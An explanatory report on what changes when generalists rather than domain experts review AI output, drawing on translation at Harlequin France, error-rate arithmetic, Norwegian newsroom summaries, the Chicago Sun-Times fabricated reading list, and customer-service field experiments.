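# Replacing domain experts with generalist reviewers of AI output in real workplaces

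## What changes when a generalist checks AI output instead of an expert?

When a machine translation system translated an eBay help page into Brazilian Portuguese in 2024, it left out the sentence telling customers they need an account to bid at auction. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, list this omission among the few errors a reader can find only by comparing the translation with the English.

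Employers in publishing, customer service, software and medicine now use AI for work that trained people used to do, and some have generalist reviewers rather than domain experts check it. A domain expert, such as a translator, radiologist or software engineer, has enough training and practice in a field to do the work under review. A generalist reviewer approves, corrects or rejects AI output that they could not have produced themselves. The label depends on the task as much as on the person, so a radiologist who signs off an AI-drafted lease is a generalist reviewer.

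Employers have legitimate reasons to use generalists instead of experts, most obviously cost and speed. The introduction to the International Organization for Standardization's standard on correcting machine translation (ISO, 2017) says that agencies and clients use machine translation when deadlines are very tight or budgets are reduced, and for material that would otherwise stay untranslated. For such material, the realistic alternative to a cheap check is sometimes no translation at all. But the introduction also says that the quality of the result depends on human translators and their competence, so it supports using machine translation, but not having generalists check it.

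Experts are also scarce. Cedric Savarese, who runs the software company FormAssembly, argues in VentureBeat that simple work piles up waiting for highly skilled people to review it. He wants a generalist to act as a "trust layer" who decides what passes and defers to a specialist when the stakes are high. This is a vendor's opinion without measurements, but the backlog is a real drawback of insisting on experts.

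AI now beats people at some tasks, so a human check may add little or even do harm. Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Stronger models produced better work until a human reviewer joined the process, and reviewers often edited strong output back toward average. Fuqua's newsletter is a second-hand account, so this result still needs to be confirmed. Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, accepts that knowledge work takes less effort to produce with AI, and mentions an AI-made counterexample to a longstanding conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Jarrahi argues that understanding and verifying the work take as much effort as before.

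### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, an employer replaces experts with cheaper reviewers, who lack the experts' qualifications and read every AI draft before it goes out. Translators in France have accused the romance publisher Harlequin of something similar.

Some employers keep a few experts and send them only flagged cases. A generalist may flag the cases, as in Savarese's proposal, or they may be flagged automatically based on the AI's own confidence score. Either way, the experts never see errors in cases that weren't flagged.

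Sometimes the non-expert who prompts the AI is also the only person who reads and approves the result. Savarese cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 27% of AI-assisted work was tasks that people would otherwise have left undone for lack of time or expertise. Some of that is pure gain, but the organisation may never have employed anyone able to check such work.

Besides the three arrangements covered here, a fourth serves as a comparison, because the experts stay and still check everything but have too much to check. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in New Zealand. They report that a "content creator" with no expertise in the subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours repairing. They estimate that the creator once did about 80% of the work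 and now does less than 20%. One senior manager told them of a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

This kind of overload can lead to rubber-stamping, or approving output without doing the checking that approval implies. It can also lead to the first arrangement, as Tate and Yang describe, when exhausted experts resign and are replaced by more junior colleagues who trust the AI more readily. The juniors may never acquire the missing skill if the AI does the work they would have learned on. This is a form of deskilling, which means losing a skill or failing to acquire it because a machine does the task.

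### What a reviewer can check the work against

A reviewer can check AI output against roughly four things: the text's own consistency, general knowledge of the world, the source the AI worked from, and knowledge of how people in the field do the job. A generalist can use the first two and may be able to use the third, if they can read the source, but by definition they lack the fourth.

| Kind of error | The text itself | General knowledge | The source | Knowledge of the work |
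|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface slip (spelling, grammar, a word left untranslated) | Reveals it | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Seldom needed |
| Contradiction | Reveals it if both statements are in the text | Reveals a clash with familiar facts | Reveals a clash with the original | Reveals a clash with specialist facts |
| Mistranslation | Only if the result is odd or inconsistent | Only if the result is implausible | Reveals it | Helps to choose the right term |
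| Wrong method | Rarely | Only if the result is absurd | Rarely | Reveals it |
| Omission | Only if it leaves a visible gap | Only if the reader expects the missing item | Reveals it, if the reader compares point by point | Reveals a missing step that no source mentions |

Picinini and Castilho had four professional translators mark errors in machine translations, first without the English source and a week later with it. They judged that the Portuguese text alone could reveal 325 of the 333 reported errors. For example, one system translated "wall" with three different Portuguese words in a passage on the Great Wall of China. Two of the words were wrong, and the inconsistency revealed the mistake. In the other eight cases, the mistranslation was still good Portuguese, as when a "steep" mountain ridge became an "incredible" one.

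This is good evidence that most translation errors leave some sign in the translation itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether a generalist would notice those signs, since the readers were experienced translators who knew English. Even among them, one marked 6 errors and another marked 46 in the same 41 sentences when they worked without the English source. The first found 17 once the source was available.

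ISO's rules for human translators show how much expertise the profession expects of a checker. ISO's *Translation services* (2015) separates "revision", which compares the translation with the source, from "review", which looks at the translation alone. A reviser must have all the competences of a translator, and a reviewer must be a specialist in the subject. A generalist meets neither requirement. In ISO's 2017 standard, post-editing, the correction of a machine translation, involves three texts: the source, the machine's output and the final version. Monolingual post-editing is done without the source, because the editor cannot read its language. ISO (2019) notes that practitioners use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably for a comparison with the source, so a client who is told that a text was reviewed cannot tell whether anyone compared it with the source.

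A generalist can sometimes catch a serious error that looks technical. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Anyone who knows the consultation took place by telephone can see the problem without medical training.

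Omissions are harder to catch because there is no wrong text for the reader to notice. They are also common. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that evaluates AI, cite three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. A generalist with the transcript could in principle list its facts and check each one against the note, but would need medical knowledge to decide which missing facts matter.

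*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a work on mathematics teaching, separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. This is the most useful distinction for wrong methods. A student who cannot solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether the two sides agree. This check is bounded because it takes little effort and shows whether the solution is right without anyone redoing the work. Judging whether a population's growth calls for an exponential model or one that levels off is unbounded, because no such test exists. It takes nearly as much competence as building the model, and Osano thinks it often takes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

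Osano's argument is about students and doesn't measure workplaces, but it explains why generalists' chances of success vary so much from job to job. Where a bounded check exists, lacking the expertise to do the work may hardly matter. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of studies about researchers, suggests that expertise does matter in open-ended work, which is consistent with Osano's argument. Domain expertise and oversight of outputs was the competency those studies reported most often, and the review warns that people without command of the topic may accept plausible but flawed results.

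Both generalists and experts can still miss errors they are able to catch because of automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the machine did not flag.

### The arithmetic of escaped errors

Two numbers determine how much harm gets past a reviewer. One is the AI's error rate, *e*, the share of its outputs that contain an error. The other is the reviewer's detection rate, *d*, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. An error that passes review and reaches a reader, customer, patient or live system is an escaped error. If each faulty output contains one error, and the reviewer fixes whatever they catch, then

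Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *d*).

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the same expression for institutions such as patent offices. The figures below are invented to show how the expression behaves, and they assume that the reviewer never changes a correct output.

| Illustrative case | AI error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped | Approved unchanged |
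|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 | 960 |
| Generalist | 5% | 30% | 15 | 35 | 985 |
| Generalist, better AI | 1.4% | 30% | 4 | 10 | 996 |
| Expert, better AI | 1.4% | 80% | 11 | 3 | 989 |

With the same AI, the generalist misses three and a half times as many errors as the expert. To match the 10 errors the expert missed before, the AI's error rate has to fall from 5% to about 1.4% (5% × 0.2 ÷ 0.7). That is a large but possible improvement, and an employer whose AI has improved that much can switch to a generalist without letting more errors through than before. Keeping the expert on the better system would reduce missed errors to 3, so the employer who switches gives up that reduction in exchange for cheaper review. This may be sensible, depending on how much a missed error costs.

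The acceptance rate in the last column, the share of outputs that a reviewer approves unchanged, can mislead. An organisation gets this figure without extra work, and with the original AI it looks better under the generalist (98.5%) than under the expert (96%). Naito makes the general point that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers catch. An acceptance rate of 98.5% could equally come from a generalist who misses 35 errors in 1,000 outputs or from an expert who checks a system with an error rate of about 1.9% and misses four.

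Real reviewers differ from the formula in several ways, most of which make the generalist less effective. One is that a reviewer who catches an error may not be able to fix it. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task and succeeds only as often as they would have without the AI. A generalist could not have done the task, so catching errors helps little unless they can pass the case to someone who can. If the generalist in the example fixes half of the errors they catch, about 43 errors get through instead of 35.

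Errors also get through when an expert reviews only the flagged cases. If the flags cover 40% of the errors and the expert catches 80% of those, the combined detection rate is 32%, barely above the generalist's.

Reviewers also spoil good work. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects or changes, and it matters more as the AI improves, because a larger share of the outputs are then correct. If 1% of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a generalist who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs fixes 3 outputs and wrongly changes about 10. Many of those changes will be harmless. Still, this is one way the result Fuqua describes could happen, and it is the best argument for having no generalist review on some tasks.

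The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but it probably falls as errors become rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer, and they missed 51.1% of them when 10% of the images were cancerous. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because voting amplifies errors that most people make.

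Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If vigilance falls, the gap between experts and generalists can narrow. In 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 1.4%, an expert whose detection rate falls from 80% to 50% misses about 7 errors instead of 3, while a generalist whose rate falls from 30% to 20% misses about 11 instead of 10.

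Higher volume can also undo the gain. Naito points out that failures increase whenever output grows faster than the error rate falls. If the employer with the better AI and the generalist reviewer also produces five times as much, 50 errors get through, compared with 10 when the expert did the checking.

Both rates therefore need to be measured, and the numbers in the table are no substitute. The expert's 80% may well be too high. Biro and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fox and colleagues, planted errors in material that physicians then reviewed. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether they were omissions or objective mistakes.

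The direct way to estimate *d* is to seed errors, which means planting them on purpose to see whether reviewers catch them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a careful form of this test, in which the tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known change. To estimate *e*, an expert has to recheck a random sample of the AI's output, including what the reviewer approved. An employer that has dismissed all its experts will have to hire some back to do this.

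Few organisations seem to have done this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in investigations based on publicly available information. It found only one directly relevant result, in which ten expert reviewers judged deliberately misleading threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

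## What happened when publishers moved checking away from translators and specialist editors?

### Harlequin France

Harlequin France, owned by HarperCollins, sells short romances translated from English. In November 2025 it began telephoning its regular translators to say that their current contracts would be the last. The main account is a press release from 15 December, *Bradage de la traduction, plan social invisible* (2025), whose title means roughly "Selling translation off cheap, an invisible mass layoff". ATLF, the French association of literary translators, wrote it with En chair et en os ("in flesh and bone"), a collective that campaigns for human translation.

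According to the release, several dozen translators had received the call. Harlequin was moving its books, one series at a time, to a communications agency called Fluent Planet. To save working time, the agency would run the texts through machine translation software and hire freelance proofreaders to post-edit the French output. ATLF knew of no other French publisher that had done this on a large scale. The translators were freelancers with no right to notice or unemployment pay. They were offered only lower-paid work for Fluent Planet, which many refused.

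HarperCollins France told Publishers Weekly that it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators use AI tools for part of their work, and that no Harlequin series had been translated by machine alone. It also cited falling sales and a wish to keep prices low, at €4.99 for a book in its Azur series. Fluent Planet made a stronger claim, telling the trade magazine The Bookseller that its method includes "systematic human translation carried out by professional literary translators" (Allen, *Harlequin France is firing its human translators*).

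The publisher's denial is compatible with the translators' account, because a machine draft that a proofreader has corrected is no longer machine translation alone. The word "tests" is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. HarperCollins France also confirmed to the magazine Livres Hebdo that Fluent Planet would translate the Azur series "désormais" ("from now on"), according to a passage quoted in Teach Me Tonight's *Harlequin France and AI Translation* (2025).

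ATLF's *Rapport activités 2025* (2026), published in April, traces the translators' account to one translator who reported losing the work. The association asked others to come forward and issued the press release once their replies had confirmed the story. According to the report, the replies established that regular translators for at least two series, Azur and Black Rose, were no longer being given translations, though some had worked on the series for decades. They were offered post-editing for Fluent Planet instead, at a third of the translation rate. The association expects the dispute to continue over the data used to train Fluent Planet's AI.

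Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Hershberger (2026), in *Harlequin France Shifts to AI Translation*, mentions that freelance editors will proof the translations, but takes this from the translators' letter. A New York Times article from February 2026, quoted in Language Hat's *Two Translation Stories*, still referred to tests. No results from those tests seem to have been published.

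Both sides therefore agree that Fluent Planet is using both AI and people to work on Harlequin's books. They disagree about whether Harlequin is testing this arrangement or switching to it, and about who the people are.

### Can the new reviewers read English?

Nobody outside the arrangement seems to know whether the proofreaders will see the English text or can read English. The press release says that they will post-edit "la sortie machine en français" (the machine's output in French), but it doesn't specify either point. The word "relecteurs" (proofreaders) doesn't settle the matter, because translators are asked to do this kind of work too. In a 2022 ATLF survey, 14% of translators had received requests to post-edit an AI translation, and clients often called the job "revision" or "relecture".

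ATLF's activity report points partly the other way. If Fluent Planet's post-editing went to translators whom Harlequin had dropped, the reviewers could have done the whole translation themselves and would be domain experts working on worse terms. But many translators refused, so other people may be doing the work, and nobody has published their qualifications. The case is therefore weaker evidence about generalist reviewers than the headlines suggest.

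It also matters whether a reviewer has time to compare the translation with the English original. In The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough To Translate Literature?*, the translator Peter Breum, who enjoys post-editing, says that five hours of it yield as much finished text as ten hours of translating. Someone who works twice as fast for a third of the rate earns a third less per hour, and would have to work three times as fast to earn as much as before. The obvious step to skip is the comparison with the original, but a translator who skips it loses most of the advantage of knowing the source language.

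Other publishers use machine translation but keep translators. The Markup describes Nuanxed, a company that had produced more than 900 book translations, mainly commercial fiction. Its translators correct the machine's draft in a program that also shows the original text, so they don't have to guess what it said. Breum says his pay is about as good as before, or slightly better. But Sean Bye, a translator from Polish who was then running the American Literary Translators Association, thinks translators would very often do better to start from scratch.

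### What a post-editor does with a sentence

A post-editor with both texts first works out what the original sentence means, then checks that the machine's version agrees on who did what to whom, preserves every "not", and leaves nothing out. They keep whatever wording they can and repair the rest. Finally, they read the whole passage to see whether it works as French prose. Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* describes this job, saying that clients want translators to cross-reference the machine's version against the original for a fraction of the normal price.

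A monolingual post-editor sees only the machine translation, so the only sign of an error is a passage that reads oddly. The editor then guesses what the original said and rewrites the passage to match. An error can remain if the mistranslation reads naturally or the editor guesses wrong.

The first kind of failure has probably become more typical as machine translation has improved. Older systems often produced broken grammar, so readers could tell something might be wrong. When newer systems get the meaning wrong, the sentence usually still sounds right. Kira Josefsson, a freelancer who organises for translators' rights in the National Writers Union, told The Markup that this forces translators to "operate with suspicion towards the text".

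The Markup also reports that Russell Scott Valentino, a professor of Slavic languages, had ChatGPT translate part of a Bosnian short story in 2023. The translation was serviceable, with some awkward phrases, but it called a character "Black" where the original says dark-skinned. Given the story's setting, the character is more likely Jewish or Romani. Most editors would have left "Black" alone because it is good English. An editor who knew the region well might have doubted it, but would still have needed the original to check. Valentino said he could work with such a draft, "knowing what I know".

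Another New York Times story that Language Hat quotes shows the second kind of failure. The reporter Kashmir Hill was interviewing a Mandarin speaker, Hong Liang, through a translation app. Liang said she had caught Covid soon after her husband met her at the airport with a loving sign, and had thought she was going to die. The app translated the Chinese name for Covid literally, as "new crown". Hill noticed that something was wrong and cleared up the confusion by asking whether the gesture had been so romantic that Liang could die. An editor with only the translated text would have had to guess, and the romantic reading would have fitted very well in a romance novel.

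Reviewers who have the original text can still be influenced by the machine's translation. In an experiment in Vienna, the linguist Waltraud Kolb found that translators who post-edited stayed closer to the machine's wording and translated more literally. But because they had the original, they could see where the machine had gone wrong.

### How well editors do without the original

The most favourable result for monolingual post-editing is from 2014. In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, Schwartz gave one editor a French scientific article to put into English. The editor was a native English speaker who knew the article's subject well but knew no French. Schwartz calls this person a domain expert, which is fair for the science, but as a reviewer of translation the editor was a generalist with the advantage of knowing what a paper in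 the field was likely to say.

Schwartz split the article into 241 segments, mostly sentences, and ran them through three translation systems. For each segment, the editor saw all three versions, wrote a fluent English sentence using whatever was useful in them, and recorded how sure they were of the meaning. A bilingual editor then dealt with the segments the first editor was unsure about. Finally, a bilingual judge who had not worked on the text compared every segment with the French.

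The editor was confident about 209 segments, or 86.7%, and asked for help with the other 32. The judge found 202 of the 209 completely correct. Of the remaining seven, four had minor faults, such as a poor choice of word. Two were wrong and also badly formed in English, so a more careful reader might have caught them. The last one left out a whole clause of the French, which changed the meaning, but the English was fluent and nothing in it would have led anyone to look for the missing clause.

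This is a good result, because three serious errors in 209 segments may be tolerable for many purposes and the bilingual editor had to handle only about one segment in eight. The editing was also substantial. The finished text differs from Google Translate's version by about 35 word changes for every 100 words, though some of those changes will have been matters of style.

The editor's skill at catching errors is harder to judge. Nobody rated the three systems' raw output for accuracy, so we don't know how many errors the editor started with or what share the editor caught. The 202 correct segments show the quality of the finished text, which is partly due to the systems' output.

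The study also had only one editor and one article, and an earlier experiment, whose data Schwartz reanalyses in the same paper, suggests that editors vary a lot. Eight editors who knew no Russian corrected machine translations from Russian into English without the original, and a judge who also knew no Russian marked each sentence right or wrong. The editors got 71% right on sentences that had been translated into Russian from English. On sentences first written in Russian they got 57% right, with individual editors ranging from 40% to 69%. A Harlequin novel is like the second group because it is translated from the language it was written in.

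We can't attribute the whole difference between 57% and 97% to subject knowledge, because the languages, texts and judges also differed, and Russian is harder to translate into English than French is. The results fit Schwartz's idea that knowing the subject helps, but they don't show how much.

Both experiments are also old, so their results could overstate or understate how well monolingual editors would do today. Today's systems make far fewer errors, so an editor has less to catch. But errors in 2014 were more often obvious, and Schwartz's editor could also compare three versions of each sentence, where a disagreement would have signalled a possible error. Today's monolingual editors most likely miss fewer errors in total but catch a smaller share of them.

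No study since 2025 seems to have directly compared reviewers who can read the source with reviewers who can't, using the same language-model translations. Picinini and Castilho's experiment is the closest, but all their readers were translators who knew English.

### When a language model does the post-editing

Some translation companies now use a language model for post-editing. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026), a paper for the European Association for Machine Translation's conference, evaluates such a system at Welocalize, where both authors work. The model corrects a first translation using the English source, style rules and examples of approved translations. Unlike a monolingual editor, it can compare the translation with the source.

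Five systems each translated the same set of about 6,600 English segments. Sixty professional translators then marked the errors without knowing which system had produced each translation. The table shows each system's share of the errors.

| System | Share of all errors | Share of major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, then AI post-editing | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Welocalize's usual production mix, then AI post-editing | 19.1% | 21.7% |
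| Google Translate alone | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Language model translating directly | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| DeepL alone | 23.6% | 25.0% |

Google Translate's output had about a third fewer severe errors after AI post-editing. But the company's usual production mix, after post-editing by the same AI, had slightly more severe errors than unedited Google Translate output.

The main suspected cause is the "fuzzy match". Translation companies store old translations, and when a new sentence is at least 75% similar to an old one, the software reuses the old translation as a starting point. Fuzzy matches made up 19% of the segments in the production mix but accounted for 33% of its severe errors. A fuzzy match is usually a fluent human translation of a slightly different sentence, so it has the same weakness as a fluent mistranslation. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that the model tends to preserve or amplify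 the faults in these matches, though they haven't tested this separately. They counted errors in the finished text, so they can't tell which the model left in and which it added.

In the study, the production mix scored slightly higher than the version based on Google Translate alone on automatic measures of how closely a translation resembles a human one, but the translators found more severe errors in the mix. A company that relied only on the automatic scores to avoid paying for expert review would have picked the worse system. The mix may have scored higher partly because it contains old human translations, which naturally resemble other human translations.

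The comparison favors AI post-editing, because Google Translate and DeepL had no style rules or approved examples. Still, it reflects how Welocalize would use them in practice. The texts were also commercial and technical, with no fiction. Severe errors were most common in medical device documents, where even the best system averaged 0.22 per segment, compared with 0.06 in marketing.

The study did not include a human reviewer after the AI post-editor. If a publisher added one who read only the target language, the AI would probably already have removed most of the errors that look wrong on the page, leaving the ones the reviewer is worst at finding. Such a reviewer might still be worth paying for style, but their review would hardly count as a check on accuracy.

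### Newsrooms where the checker knows the story

An AI summary of a news article is much easier to check than a translated novel. The article is short and in the reviewer's own language, and sometimes the reviewer wrote it.

Norwegian newspapers took up AI summaries early. In September 2023 VG, the country's largest paper, published one reporting that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. In fact, a photographer had taken pictures of him playing a Viking. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, traces the mistake to a single word that the model misread. The sports editor apologised. At the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication.

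*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a fuller arrangement at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner as VG. Reporters there publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. They write each story themselves, and AI then produces a short version, which the reporter and then an editor check.

Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check a summary, and the editor takes another minute or two. Writing one by hand would take three to five minutes. About one in ten summaries needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. Invented facts are "almost never" the problem, and the paper knows of no critical mistake that it has published this way.

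These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner says that nobody at the three news organisations he asked had measured anything. Two of the three, Bergens Tidende and its owner Schibsted Media, help fund his research centre.

Even so, Trattner's explanation is convincing. Reporters already know what a correct summary would contain, so they are well placed to notice when the main point is missing. Generalists find such omissions the hardest errors to catch. Trattner contrasts this with a survey of 1,150 US employees, who said that each piece of polished but faulty AI work they received took nearly two hours to deal with. He argues that checkers in offices often have to start by working out what the right answer would look like. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the survey covered longer documents and relied on people's own estimates, but his explanation is plausible.

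He also concedes that the task itself may be the reason. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told him that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Vold was talking about summaries of a finished text, which leave less room for fabrication. No newspaper seems to have tried to separate the two explanations by giving the same summaries to the reporters who wrote the stories and to colleagues who didn't.

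### The reading list that nobody checked

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented books to real authors. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel supposedly by Isabel Allende. The list was part of a summer supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by the media group Hearst, and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried it too. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who compiled the list, admitted that he had used AI and had not checked its output. Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said its editorial staff had not reviewed the supplement before it was printed. It is less clear what, if anything, editors at King Features checked.

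Checking the list required no expertise. Anyone could have typed the titles into a library catalogue and found ten of them missing within a few minutes. This is a bounded check in Osano's sense, and a generalist would have done it about as well as a critic. People sometimes cite this as a case of missing expertise, and a books editor would certainly have been suspicious of a new Allende novel that no publisher had announced. But the list got into print because the writer skipped the check and the newspaper assumed its supplier had done it.

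A reader who knew nothing about football could also have caught the error in the Haaland summary, because the article showed that nobody had fired a gun. To catch errors like these, a newspaper needs someone with the source, a few minutes and clear responsibility for checking. Those aren't enough to catch mistranslations in a novel if the French proofreader can't read the English original.

### What publishers have counted

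HarperCollins France has discussed its sales and prices, and ATLF has collected evidence about contracts and pay. Neither has published anything on whether the new French books accurately translate the English originals. Sales and complaints won't reveal this, because most buyers never see the English version and have no reason to complain when they read "incredible" where the author wrote "steep".

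Some errors of meaning will do no harm in a €4.99 romance, and if falling sales would otherwise have closed the series, a cheaper translation might be better for readers than none. That argument is stronger for books that would never have had a translator, and Azur's books had translators until the publisher dropped them. It also depends on how many errors there are and how serious they are, which nobody has reported. A separate concern is whether the translators who lost the work will keep their skills.

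VG uses AI to suggest headlines and search terms for its roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. This rejection rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show how many errors got through.

Schwartz's study shows what it takes to count translation errors properly. His bilingual judge estimated that correcting the errors left in the finished article would take about 15 minutes. Finding them was the harder part, because it meant comparing all 241 segments with the French. A publisher could make the same comparison for a few chapters from each series, before and after the change. Harlequin France could ask the translators it has just stopped giving translations to, since they are qualified to do it.

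## What do customer service deployments show about people who supervise AI replies?

Customer service companies have measured far more than publishers have. Chat systems record every message, and customers rate the service or come back with the same problem, so researchers can run experiments on hundreds or thousands of workers at once. Three large field studies of people who work with AI-written replies measured how long conversations took, how customers felt about them and, roughly, whether the problem went away. None measured what share of the AI's wrong replies the workers caught.

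The workers also count as domain experts rather than generalist reviewers, because they answer customers for a living and could have written the replies themselves, although many were only months into the job. The closest comparison to one between experts and generalists is between the strongest and weakest agents.

### Checking before or after the customer reads the reply

In one form of the job, the AI drafts a reply and the worker sends it, edits it or writes something else. A wrong draft does no harm unless the worker sends it. In the other form, the AI talks to the customer directly while the worker monitors the chat and takes over if it goes badly. By then the customer has often read the wrong reply, so the worker can only repair the damage.

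*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer had paid 653 for an item and got back only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. A worker then took over, found a service fee that the customer's refund claim had left out, and refunded the rest. Because the AI's reply looked reasonable, the worker had to know how the platform handles refunds.

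Companies can start with the first form and move to the second. *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)*, a product page from the vendor ASAPP, recommends starting with an "Approver mode," in which a person reviews each reply before it goes out, and reducing oversight later. Reducing oversight makes sense if the company knows how many drafts were wrong and how many of those its approvers caught.

### Approving drafts

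The oldest of the three studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 support agents for a large software company, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, and agents could ignore them. It ran on an early GPT-3 model, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the productivity gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents also kept some of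 their gains during software outages, so they had probably learned something from the suggestions.

This result is encouraging for employers who want to use less experienced staff. But it shows how well the agent and the AI did together, not how well the agent checked the AI. If most suggestions were better than what a novice would have written, a novice could have improved just by sending them unread.

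*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to how people check AI replies. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents who handled refunds, exchanges and other after-sales problems on Taobao. Another 3,045 worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agent could send a draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

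Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It raised the average customer rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant made conversations quicker and more pleasant but gave agents no new powers to solve problems, so customers got the same remedies.

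Agents differed widely around these averages. The table sorts agents into fifths by their ratings before the experiment. Its last two columns show how often agents used an AI suggestion, with or without edits, depending on whether it matched the problem type the agent recorded at the end of the chat.

| Agents by earlier rating | Effect of access on rating | Effect on repeat contacts | Suggestion used when it matched | Suggestion used when it didn't |
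|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | None detected | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | None detected | 26.7% | 22.6% |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | None detected | 23.1% | 19.7% |
| Fourth fifth | None detected | None detected | 19.1% | 16.0% |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points | 19.7% | 15.5% |

The rating effects for the top and bottom groups may be exaggerated. Some agents have low ratings partly through bad luck, and their ratings would tend to recover without AI, just as lucky agents' ratings would tend to fall. Comparing each group with its own control agents would remove this drift, but the published regressions don't seem to include a separate trend for each group. The estimated effects are also suspiciously close to the before-and-after changes among agents with the assistant, which were +0.80 in the lowest fifth and −0.16 in the highest. But Brynjolfsson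 and colleagues found a similar pattern at a different company, so some of the effect is probably real.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant may have made the best agents worse by disrupting the way they worked, though they can't rule out other explanations. Top agents who used it spent more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply in the later stages of a conversation, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions. Their customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes. Sending bad suggestions doesn't seem to be the main reason they did worse, since top agents used suggestions less than half as often as the weakest agents did.

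### Did agents send wrong suggestions?

Agents almost certainly sent some AI suggestions that didn't fit the customer's problem. Across all agents, the usage rate was 22.8% when the suggestion matched the problem the agent later recorded and 19.1% when it didn't. Judging from the usage figures, about a third of chats had a mismatch, so agents must have used thousands of mismatched suggestions.

We can't treat every mismatch as an error, though. Ni and colleagues inferred the AI's diagnosis from keywords, and counted a suggestion as a mismatch when the keywords didn't fit any category. They also counted vague suggestions such as "How may I help you?" as mismatches unless it was the customer's first contact, although sending one does little harm. A suggestion that matched could also be wrong, because it can name the right type of problem but propose the wrong solution.

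The same figures show why a detection rate means little on its own. If we counted every unused mismatch as a caught error, the agents' detection rate would be about 81%, but their false alarm rate would be 77%, because they also left that share of the matching suggestions unused. Agents who ignored four in five suggestions without reading them would score about as well. Most unused suggestions probably just mean that the agent preferred to write the reply.

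Better agents may have been more selective. When there was a mismatch, the top fifth of agents used suggestions about 20% less often in relative terms, and the bottom fifth about 8% less often. Ni and colleagues instead compare the drops in percentage points, 4.2 for the top group and 3.4 for the bottom, and see no evidence that top agents are better at detecting AI errors. The weakest agents used mismatched suggestions more than twice as often as the strongest, mainly because they used more suggestions of every kind.

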